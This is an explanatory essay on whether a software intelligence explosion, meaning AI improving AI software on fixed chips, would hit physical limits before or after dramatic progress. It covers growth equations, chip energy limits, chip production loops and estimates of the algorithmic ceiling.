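# Would physical limits stop a software intelligence explosion before or after dramatic AI progress?

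## What is a software intelligence explosion, and what could slow it?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the stock of computer chips stays about fixed. Software here means everything that improves AI other than more computing power: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model. Computing power, or compute, is used to train AI, run it and test research ideas. The loop cannot go on forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Researchers disagree about how soon it would end and how far AI would have come by then.

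### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument twice. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once people could put a machine to work designing a better machine. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a "singularity" to this passage.

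Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long each takes to build. His premises would still hold if each machine added half as much improvement as the one before it, but capabilities would then soon level off. Most later work has gone into estimating these two quantities.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, software advances alone produce this acceleration. The paper concentrates on software because it allows a much quicker feedback loop. A company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost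 at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

### The loop, step by step

An AI company with a fixed number of chips could run many copies of an AI system that can do research, and have them look for better software. If they find a way to run the same system with half the computation, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If they find a better training method, the company can train a more capable system on the chips it already has. The larger or more capable research workforce then looks for the next improvement.

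Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute without any new chips.

The loop closes completely only when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI can do every task of the researchers at an AI company. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the Oxford research institute Forethought, calls AI that can do this ASARA. Before full automation, people still do part of the work, so doubling AI labour does not double total labour.

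Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that the automated workforce would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI alone can generate per day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million.

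That calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher costs about as much to run as today's systems, which may be wrong. The first systems to match experts across the board may need to think for a very long time to do so. In Forethought's example, a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so 10 million copies would at first match only a few thousand people. The size of the workforce at the start of the loop is therefore quite uncertain. But efficiency improvements would then lower the cost, and whether the loop accelerates depends more on how the workforce grows than on its starting size.

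### The standard equation

To model that growth, writers on the subject borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research turns into technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and E is research effort. The exponent λ gives the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many people working at the same time make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0, the same effort keeps producing the same percentage gain in A, but if β is above 0, that gain shrinks as A rises.

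With research fully automated and the chips fixed, effort grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up with every doubling if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

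This condition is usually stated in terms of the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Suppose people do all the research, and their effort grows by a steady percentage every year. The extra effort raises the growth rate of software (through E^λ), while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it (through A^(−β)). The two effects cancel when software grows λ/β times as fast as effort. So r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which researchers can therefore estimate from historical data before any loop exists. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles but the number of chips does not.

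In a toy model from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Further doublings raise that to four, then eight. The model's cases differ only in how many papers each further doubling takes.

| r | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months per doubling |
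|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.6 | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| about 1.7 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, including the one that explodes. So it is no objection to an intelligence explosion that research has diminishing returns. The objection has to be that returns diminish faster than the workforce grows, i.e. that each doubling needs more than twice the effort of the one before. (Historical estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.)

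There is a soft spot in all this, which is the meaning of A. If software improves only by becoming cheaper to run, the number of AI researchers rises exactly in proportion and the derivation holds. Gains in capability are harder to convert. Chan and colleagues assume that they add to effective labour one for one, admit that this is questionable, and note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. The philosopher Toby Ord is blunter. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out, a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a labour explosion, with ever more workers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter whenever that paid better. (Readers who go to Ord's paper should know that his r is the exponent 1+λ−β and not the ratio λ/β. Both pass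 1 at the same point.)

### Why the equation must fail, and what happens when it does

The months in the last row of the table (2 + 1.5 + 1.1 + 0.8 and so on) never add up to more than eight, so the model goes through infinitely many doublings in eight months. The same thing happens with more realistic inputs. In a worked case from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, so after roughly 17 months AI progress is ten times as fast as today. If that series continued, software quality would become infinite at about 19 months.

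Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. A finite number of chips can carry out only finitely many operations per second, and some problems have steps that must be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. Economists have also tested equations of this type mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than software that doubles every month. The equation could still be a good description for a while, just as exponential growth describes a young animal population well until food or space runs short. Ord adds that the equation's accelerating curve would probably break down sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

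The assumption that r stays constant must be wrong, because software has a ceiling beyond which it cannot improve. At that ceiling, no amount of effort produces another doubling, so r is 0. If r starts above 1, it must pass through 1 on the way down. Discussions of when an intelligence explosion "ends" often treat three events as one, though they can be far apart.

Acceleration ends when r falls to 1. Progress is fastest at that point, so an observer at the company would not see anything like a halt.

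Progress becomes slow when software takes at least as long to double as it did before AI took over the research. A large part of the progress can come after the explosion technically ends but before this point. Suppose software is doubling every week when r drops abruptly to 0.7 and stays there. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last. Forethought estimates that doublings took roughly six months when people did the work. Before the doubling time returns to that level, software doubles eleven more times, improving by a factor of about 2,000 in less than a year and a half.

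The standard equation with a fixed β has no ceiling. When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Progress would stop only if something outside the equation imposed a ceiling, which could be lower than the ultimate physical limit. Ord lists several candidates, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of compute, and gaps in the training data. Any of these might set a ceiling well below what physics allows, and progress would level off there if the feedback loop could not produce a different kind of AI.

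Acceleration can also end without progress immediately slowing. If each round of improvement has some minimum length (its generation time) and improves software by a fixed percentage, growth settles into a very fast but steady exponential. Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress would begin as a human-speed exponential, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a machine-speed exponential, and finally level off as software nears its ceiling.

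The proposed obstacles to an intelligence explosion affect different parts of this curve. Chan and colleagues name four: diminishing returns, limited data and limited compute for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. People could also deliberately slow down. A minimum training time limits the speed of progress but doesn't lower its ceiling. A shortage of compute for experiments could keep r below 1 from the start, so that progress never accelerates. Evidence that a bottleneck exists is therefore not enough to determine how much progress it would prevent.

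### How much progress is dramatic?

"Dramatic progress" can mean at least three years of AI progress, at the 2020 to 2024 pace, within a single year. A stronger definition requires ten years of progress in one. The baseline period matters because the pace has changed. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024.

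In those years effective compute grew about tenfold annually. Epoch AI, a research group whose work Forethought draws on, found that the compute behind leading models grew four to five times a year, and that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months, or nearly tripled each year. Multiplied together, these come to a little over ten. Three years at that pace is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a factor of ten), and ten years is a factor of 10 billion. New chips supplied more than half of this growth on a logarithmic scale, but in a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed, so software would have to supply all of it. To fit three years of progress into one, software efficiency would have to double ten times, or about once every five weeks. Fitting ten years of progress into one would take 33 doublings, or one about every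 eleven days.

The difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT gives a sense of how much such a factor matters. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and ChatGPT three years later. GPT-2 mostly produced text that sounded fluent but wandered off topic, while ChatGPT could hold an informative conversation, write working code and translate between languages. Part of that improvement came from larger models and part from new ways of training them to be useful. 80,000 Hours gives an example that starts from a later point, with 10 million digital workers. Counting only growth in the number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run, which is a bit more than threefold a year, three years of progress would increase that to about 270 million, and the workers would also be smarter. Because this jump would start from systems that could already do the work of AI researchers,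 its effects are hard to judge from those of earlier jumps.

With r at about 0.6, software in the toy model improves roughly tenfold in the first year, no more than the ordinary pace of 2020 to 2024. With r at exactly 1, it improves 64-fold, which is dramatic by most people's standards but short of the 1,000-fold yardstick. With r at about 1.7, it passes 1,000-fold in under eight months, provided that r doesn't fall during those ten doublings and the ceiling is at least that far away. A faster start can partly make up for a lower r. In a Forethought example with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes only a month and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which equals about a year and a half of normal progress.

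The question is which limit the loop reaches first, and how many doublings software has gone through by then. A ceiling only 100 times above the starting point would rule out dramatic progress however large r was. But even a ceiling a million times above it would not matter if the loop ran short of experiments after the third doubling.

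## How far are computer chips from their physical limits?

The best AI chips of 2026 use roughly four million times the minimum energy that physics allows for an ordinary operation. That gap doesn't affect a software intelligence explosion, because the chips stay the same throughout. It becomes important if the explosion lasts long enough for AI to design better chips and build more of them.

### From Landauer's limit to operations per joule

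In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (about 300 kelvins) this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase roughly 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts the limit on bit erasures into a limit on arithmetic. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, for a total of about 10 per operation, so the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, a factor of about 3 million (6.5 orders of magnitude) below the limit.

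Repeating the last step with 2026 chips hardly changes the answer. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Its power is 2.3 kilowatts, according to an unofficial source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, reaches 20.1 × 10^15. AMD has not disclosed that chip's power, but Tom's Hardware gives a projection of about 1.7 kilowatts. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X deep dive* reports that a full rack draws more than 245 kilowatts.

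| Hardware | 8-bit operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | OOMs below 3 × 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, chip alone | 1.75 × 10^16 | 2.3 kW | 7.6 × 10^12 | 6.6 |
| Rubin, whole site | 7 × 10^20 | 100 MW | 7 × 10^12 | 6.6 |
| MI455X, chip alone | 2.0 × 10^16 | about 1.7 kW | 1.2 × 10^13 | 6.4 |
| MI455X, rack of 72 | 1.4 × 10^18 | over 245 kW | under 5.9 × 10^12 | over 6.7 |

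These are peak speeds, and the figure for the whole Rubin site is probably optimistic because it assumes power settings that NVIDIA says can fit up to 40% more chips into the same power budget. Nearly two years of new chips have not visibly narrowed the gap, most likely because 10^13 was already a generous round number.

The weakest step is the assumption of 10 erasures, which counts only the bits lost between input and output, whereas a real circuit loses information at many of its gates. A transistor also needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably. Together these could easily put the practical limit 2 or 3 OOMs lower. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to move data. In current hardware, fetching a single bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, over thirty times as much as a 16-bit operation. So 6.5 OOMs is best read as an upper bound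 for conventional chips at room temperature.

### Why the present kind of chip may stop sooner

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors represent bits as electric charge and lose most of the stored energy as heat when they switch. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. They split the energy of one operation into two parts:

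E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

The first part is the cost of switching transistors, with Q the heat per switch and N the number of switches. The second is the cost of charging the wires between them, with C the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. (They assume one wire per switch, and find that leaking current is negligible in most cases.)

The calculation uses a range of values that an ideal future chip might reach for each quantity. Q runs from about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, so N is at least 30, but control circuits and other overheads could push it to 3,000. Voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. Wire length per transistor could shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190. Sampling repeatedly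 from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. At the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors, so counting only the energy of switching would overestimate efficiency by a factor of about two.

Operations on longer numbers take more energy, roughly in proportion to the square of the numbers' length, so the same limit is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip when Ho and his co-authors wrote, performs 1.4 × 10^12. The limit is 207 times higher, and people usually quote this gap, 2.3 OOMs, as the room left for improvement in the present paradigm.

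Rubin has used up surprisingly little of this headroom. At 2.3 kilowatts, it performs only about 1.7 × 10^12 operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves room for a 170-fold improvement. For 4-bit operations, the remaining factor is about 310. Much of the recent gain in advertised speed has come from using shorter numbers, and chips already use 4-bit formats, so few bits are left to remove.

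The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 OOMs, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. N is the most uncertain input, since its range spans a factor of 100 and it appears in both terms. A bigger qualification is that Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS excludes optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside the memory, any of which might beat the estimate. Any gains in the roughly 4 OOMs between their limit and Forethought's would have to come from technologies that engineers have not yet turned into competitive general-purpose AI chips.

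Neither limit is close at the human pace of progress. At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 207-fold gain in efficiency would take about 16 years, and a gain of 6.6 orders of magnitude would take about 45. Useful output can also rise faster than operations per joule. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026) that Rubin systems generate about twice as much text per megawatt as the previous generation at ordinary speeds, and about four times as much when each user wants answers quickly. This is partly because Rubin moves data in and out of memory 2.8 times as fast.

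### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it has nothing to erase. To use less energy than the limit, the circuit must also be adiabatic, meaning it moves charge gradually and recovers most of the energy. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), this combination is the only way around Landauer's limit and has no known fundamental minimum of its own. Piledriver, a 2012 processor, used a clock circuit based on this idea to save energy.

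A whole processor of this kind would be much harder to build. Adiabatic circuits save energy by switching slowly, so more of them are needed to do the same work per second. Reversible programs also have to store intermediate results or run backwards to clear them. Nobody has a good estimate of how many OOMs of energy savings would remain after this overhead.

It would also make little financial sense for an AI company today. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Chips constrain such a company much more than energy does. The energy limits show how far chips could eventually improve, but they are a poor guide to what holds computing back now.

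### Room for more chips

The other way to add compute is to make more chips. Forethought estimates how many more could run from the energy available to power them. Data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. Their share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth could then multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a little over 5 OOMs. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would multiply that by a further billion, or 9 OOMs.

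AI's starting share of world electricity is open to dispute. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), as quoted in the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), puts it at 1.5% in 2024. That looks more like the share used by all data centres. But if it were right, a rise to 30% would be only a 20-fold increase, and the total would fall to 4.8 OOMs.

The factor of 3,000 is the weakest part of the estimate. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth each year, and the planet reflects 30% of it back into space. World energy use is roughly 600 exajoules a year, so 3,000 times as much would be a third of all incoming sunlight, and the panels to collect it would have to cover much of the land and sea. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone uses it first, but fusion adds new heat, and a simple radiation balance gives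 more than 25°C of warming if fusion supplied this much energy. Even if only a tenth of that expansion were feasible, though, the estimate would drop by just one OOM.

The factor of a billion for space is arithmetically sound, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much power as the Earth intercepts, but this doesn't show that anyone could or would surround a star with solar collectors. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* gives an even larger figure. It assumes computers as cold as the background radiation of space, and at that temperature Landauer's minimum is about a hundredth of its value at room temperature.

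Time is a tighter constraint than energy. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, through both better chips and more of them. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines and factories. With today's production methods, it could double in about a year. A 300,000-fold expansion takes 18 doublings, which would last roughly two decades at that speed, after several years of shifting the economy towards heavy industry. Readers objected that advanced chip factories might expand more slowly than everything else. The author replied that these factories are a small part of total capital and that building more of them at once can make up for long construction times, but conceded that semiconductors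 needed a closer look.

Physical limits do little to rule out very fast growth at first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes this for the economy as a whole, and the numbers for chips support it.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that are slower than the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and machines that supply them.

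| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new methods into factories, and about a year to print as many chips as already exist | about 65% | about 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% | about 5 OOMs on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's output |

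The percentages are very rough estimates that set aside regulation and conflict. The software ceiling is a separate and even less certain estimate. The figure for chip technology rests on historical data in which each doubling of all research inputs yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs included equipment, but AIs doing research would at first add only thinking, so the relevant return is lower. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and more than that if they also improve their own design.

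*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will take over the loops in the order of the table. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own work to train on. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists learn through apprenticeship. Chip production needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive. The paper therefore distinguishes a software explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion that also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs all three loops. Including the additional loops raises its estimate of the chance of acceleration to about 75% for the AI-technology version and 90% for the full-stack version.

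The delays also make it reasonable to treat the chips as fixed. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold during a one-year software explosion, that growth would contribute 0.4 of the 3 orders of magnitude that dramatic progress requires.

### Could chips restart a stalled explosion?

Suppose the software loop runs out of steam. What happens next depends on the reason.

If r has fallen below 1 but software is still far from its ceiling, more chips help a lot because they run more AI researchers. In the standard equation, when compute grows at a steady rate, software's growth rate settles at r/(1−r) times that rate. If r is 0.7 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, software improves about 8.5-fold a year and effective compute grows about 21-fold. That is faster than the tenfold annual pace of 2020 to 2024, even if AI contributes nothing to chip-making, but it assumes that the extra chips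 are as useful to research as the old ones.

If software has reached its ceiling, more chips still increase effective compute, but they restart software progress only if they raise the ceiling. Davidson and colleagues think they would, because a new chip design or a much larger stock of chips makes room for algorithms that suit it. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much room. In their bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 OOMs, and the chip feedback loops later start somewhat slowly before becoming extremely fast. In their rapid scenario, software improves by 6 OOMs or more, and the resulting AI shortens chip-making delays so much that there is no noticeable pause. In their gradual scenario, software and chip technology never accelerate by themselves, and acceleration requires the full stack of software, chip technology and chip production.

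People disagree mostly about how much AI could shorten those delays. *The industrial explosion* describes an early stage in which AI directs human workers before capable robots exist, so chip production need not wait for full automation. Davidson and his co-authors point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days, although a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* identifies a harder constraint for a solar economy, which cannot grow faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds physical technology back. If it isn't, millions of AI researchers might design a much better chip in weeks and still wait years for a factory to make it.

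A restart would therefore probably come too late to determine whether the first year is dramatic. In the bumpy scenario, software supplies three years' worth of progress before the chip loops contribute much. The chip loops' 11 orders of magnitude on Earth matter more for how far AI eventually gets, and for whether progress resumes after a disappointing software explosion.

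## How much better can AI algorithms get on fixed hardware?

On fixed hardware, a software intelligence explosion can't go beyond the best programs that hardware could run. The most detailed estimate puts that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate research. That estimate starts from a comparison with the human brain and then relies on a good deal of guesswork.

### Why a ceiling must exist

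A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives 14 terabytes of fast memory for each rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 19 petabytes, or 1.6 × 10^17 bits. That memory has 2^(1.6 × 10^17) possible contents, a number with nearly 50 quadrillion digits, and every program that fits in the memory is among them. Whatever measure is used to score these programs, such as how much research they finish in a month, there is a highest score that no further work on software can beat. Adding disks would increase the number of possible programs, but it would still be finite.

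We can't tell from this argument how high the ceiling is. The best program on the list might be twice as good as today's or a trillion times as good, and nobody could ever check more than a tiny fraction of the programs.

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) scores every agent from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves goals across all possible environments. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs infinite computing power, so real machines can only approach it. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top of the scale but says he can't rule it out. He also finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power implausible, even with better algorithms, though he gives little argument for this.

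His chess example shows that the choice of scale can determine whether an improvement is finite or infinite. If a program's score I climbs steadily from 0 to 1, the improvement is finite on that scale but infinite on the scale 1/(1−I). Estimates of the software ceiling are expressed in effective compute rather than a direct score of intelligence, so reaching a ceiling 6 OOMs away would be equivalent to having a million times more chips.

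### A task with a known ceiling

For some narrow tasks, mathematicians can prove the minimum number of operations any algorithm needs. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Doing this directly for a signal of n samples takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, in wide use since 1965, takes about n log n. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that, among circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants, the best possible one takes about n·√(log n) operations.

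For a signal of a million samples, log n is about 20 (in base 2). The direct method then takes 10^12 operations and the fast 1965 method takes 2 × 10^7, a 50,000-fold improvement. The best possible method takes about 4.5 × 10^6, so the remaining improvement is at most about 4.5-fold. These counts ignore constant factors, so the remaining gain could be smaller or nil in practice. On a logarithmic scale, the 1965 method achieved nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement.

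If learning algorithms had as little room for improvement as algorithms for the Fourier transform, a software explosion would end very early. But the Fourier transform is an unusually rigid task, because each input has only one correct output and a programmer can change only how to compute it. Even so, someone who needs only the few strongest frequencies can use a faster method, because finding those is a different task.

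An AI company can use any system that does research well, whatever function it computes, and two training methods can produce entirely different networks that both do so. Many large models are already sparse: they use only a fraction of their parameters for each word fragment. By the figures Nesov uses, a model with eight times as many parameters as it uses at once gets as much from its training as an ordinary model would from three times the compute. With thirty times as many, it gets as much as an ordinary model would from six times the compute. Sparse models skip most of the multiplications, so a proof about the resources each multiplication needs doesn't rule out these gains.

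### The brain as a yardstick

No one has proved a limit on how efficiently a system can learn, so researchers start from the human brain, the only system known to learn to do what human experts do. The main estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Houlden compare a human lifetime of learning with the training of the first AI that fully automates research.

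One estimate assumes that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. The estimate assumes 10^28 operations for the AI, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. The AI would then need 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job, so matching human learning efficiency would be an improvement of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

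This step also needs an assumption about how much computation the AI uses after training. If it used far more than a brain to do an hour's work, the comparison would understate how far behind it was. Davidson and Houlden assume that an operation is equally useful in an AI and a brain. They argue that this fits their definition of full automation, in which 30 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each researcher and do the work of 900 people. Suppose a company's chips perform 10^21 operations per second. They can train the AI in just under four months and then run the equivalent of a million people. If the company has 1,000 researchers, that is about 1,000 people per researcher, which is close to 900 largely because Davidson and Houlden chose the numbers to match.

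The figures for both the brain and the AI are uncertain, so the estimated gap widens from 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6. This is the best-supported part of the estimate because brains show that a physical system can learn this efficiently, though they don't show that AI chips could run whatever algorithm the brain uses as efficiently.

### Gains beyond the brain

Human learning is unlikely to be the best possible, because evolution had to build humans out of cells, and humans have to eat and sleep and eventually die. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways software could improve on human learning.

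| Gain | Why the brain falls short | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | A life is too short to train so large a network fully | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | People spend at most about 8 hours a day on focused learning in their field | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | Most material is far from the clearest or most expert possible | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from biological constraints | Signals travel slowly, and each synapse learns only from its surroundings | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
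| Combining the best of human variation | No one person has all the helpful mutations | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome holds only about 10^9 bits | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | People must put their thoughts into words, while AIs could share internal states | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven | | | 4 to 14 |

The first row has by far the widest range. It rests on the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 DeepMind result about how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Under these laws, a model should be trained on roughly 20 word fragments per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, which correspond to parameters. If it takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, it receives only 10^9 pieces, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Reaching the recommended ratio would take some 60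 million years. A much smaller network trained on more data could perform as well with less computation. Tamay Besiroglu calculated the reduction for Davidson and Houlden as 4.5 OOMs.

That calculation depends heavily on what counts as a piece of data. Eyes and ears deliver far more than one item per second, and a higher rate would shrink the saving. The brain may also follow a different rule, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Among AI models, the best ratio of data to parameters varies with the design. Nesov uses 240 word fragments per active parameter for very sparse models, twelve times the Chinchilla figure.

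The other rows rest on rougher reasoning. For human variation, a rough calculation suggests that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to about 30 IQ points. An increase of 100 points would then be equivalent to multiplying computation by 2^(100/30), or about 10. For biological constraints, a brain can't reuse the same connection strengths in different places or adjust its whole network at once, while AI models routinely do both. But AI chips have their own constraints, such as slow access to memory. Evolution could also adapt the brain's hardware and algorithm to each other, whereas a company in the middle of a software explosion has to use the chips it already has.

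Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the AI and the brain gives 6 to 16. At the recent pace of about one OOM a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

### What newer training runs do to the estimate

How much AI algorithms can improve on fixed hardware depends on how much compute it takes to train the first AI that automates research. The more compute its training takes, the less efficient that training is compared with a brain's, and the more room there is for better software.

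Forethought's February 2025 estimate assumed a much larger training run than the August estimate, with 10^29 operations for GPT-6. This figure assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. It put the AI 5 OOMs behind human learning. Adding 4 to 12 OOMs for gains beyond the brain gave a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. The August estimate has a midpoint of 11. Half of the difference comes from its smaller training run and half from its lower upper bound on gains beyond the brain.

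The assumption about GPT-6 turned out to be far too high. Each GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before until GPT-5 broke the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It hasn't said how many operations the training took, but we can make a rough estimate from the available information. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days but doesn't give a source.

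Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 3.7 million GB200 chips running at 30% of their peak speed could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, or 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^27 in 90 to 120 days. Nesov's figure for the largest models of 2026 is almost the same, at 1.3 × 10^27 for the first and main stage of training. So GPT-6 probably took about a seventieth of the compute that the February estimate assumed.

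Other leading models may have used much less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most 10^26 operations, including the later stages of training. Nesov replied that the largest ones could still have used more.

The table below shows how the total changes with these figures. The last two rows keep the August ranges for everything except the training run.

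| Operations to train the AI that automates research | OOMs behind human learning | Total OOMs to the ceiling | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
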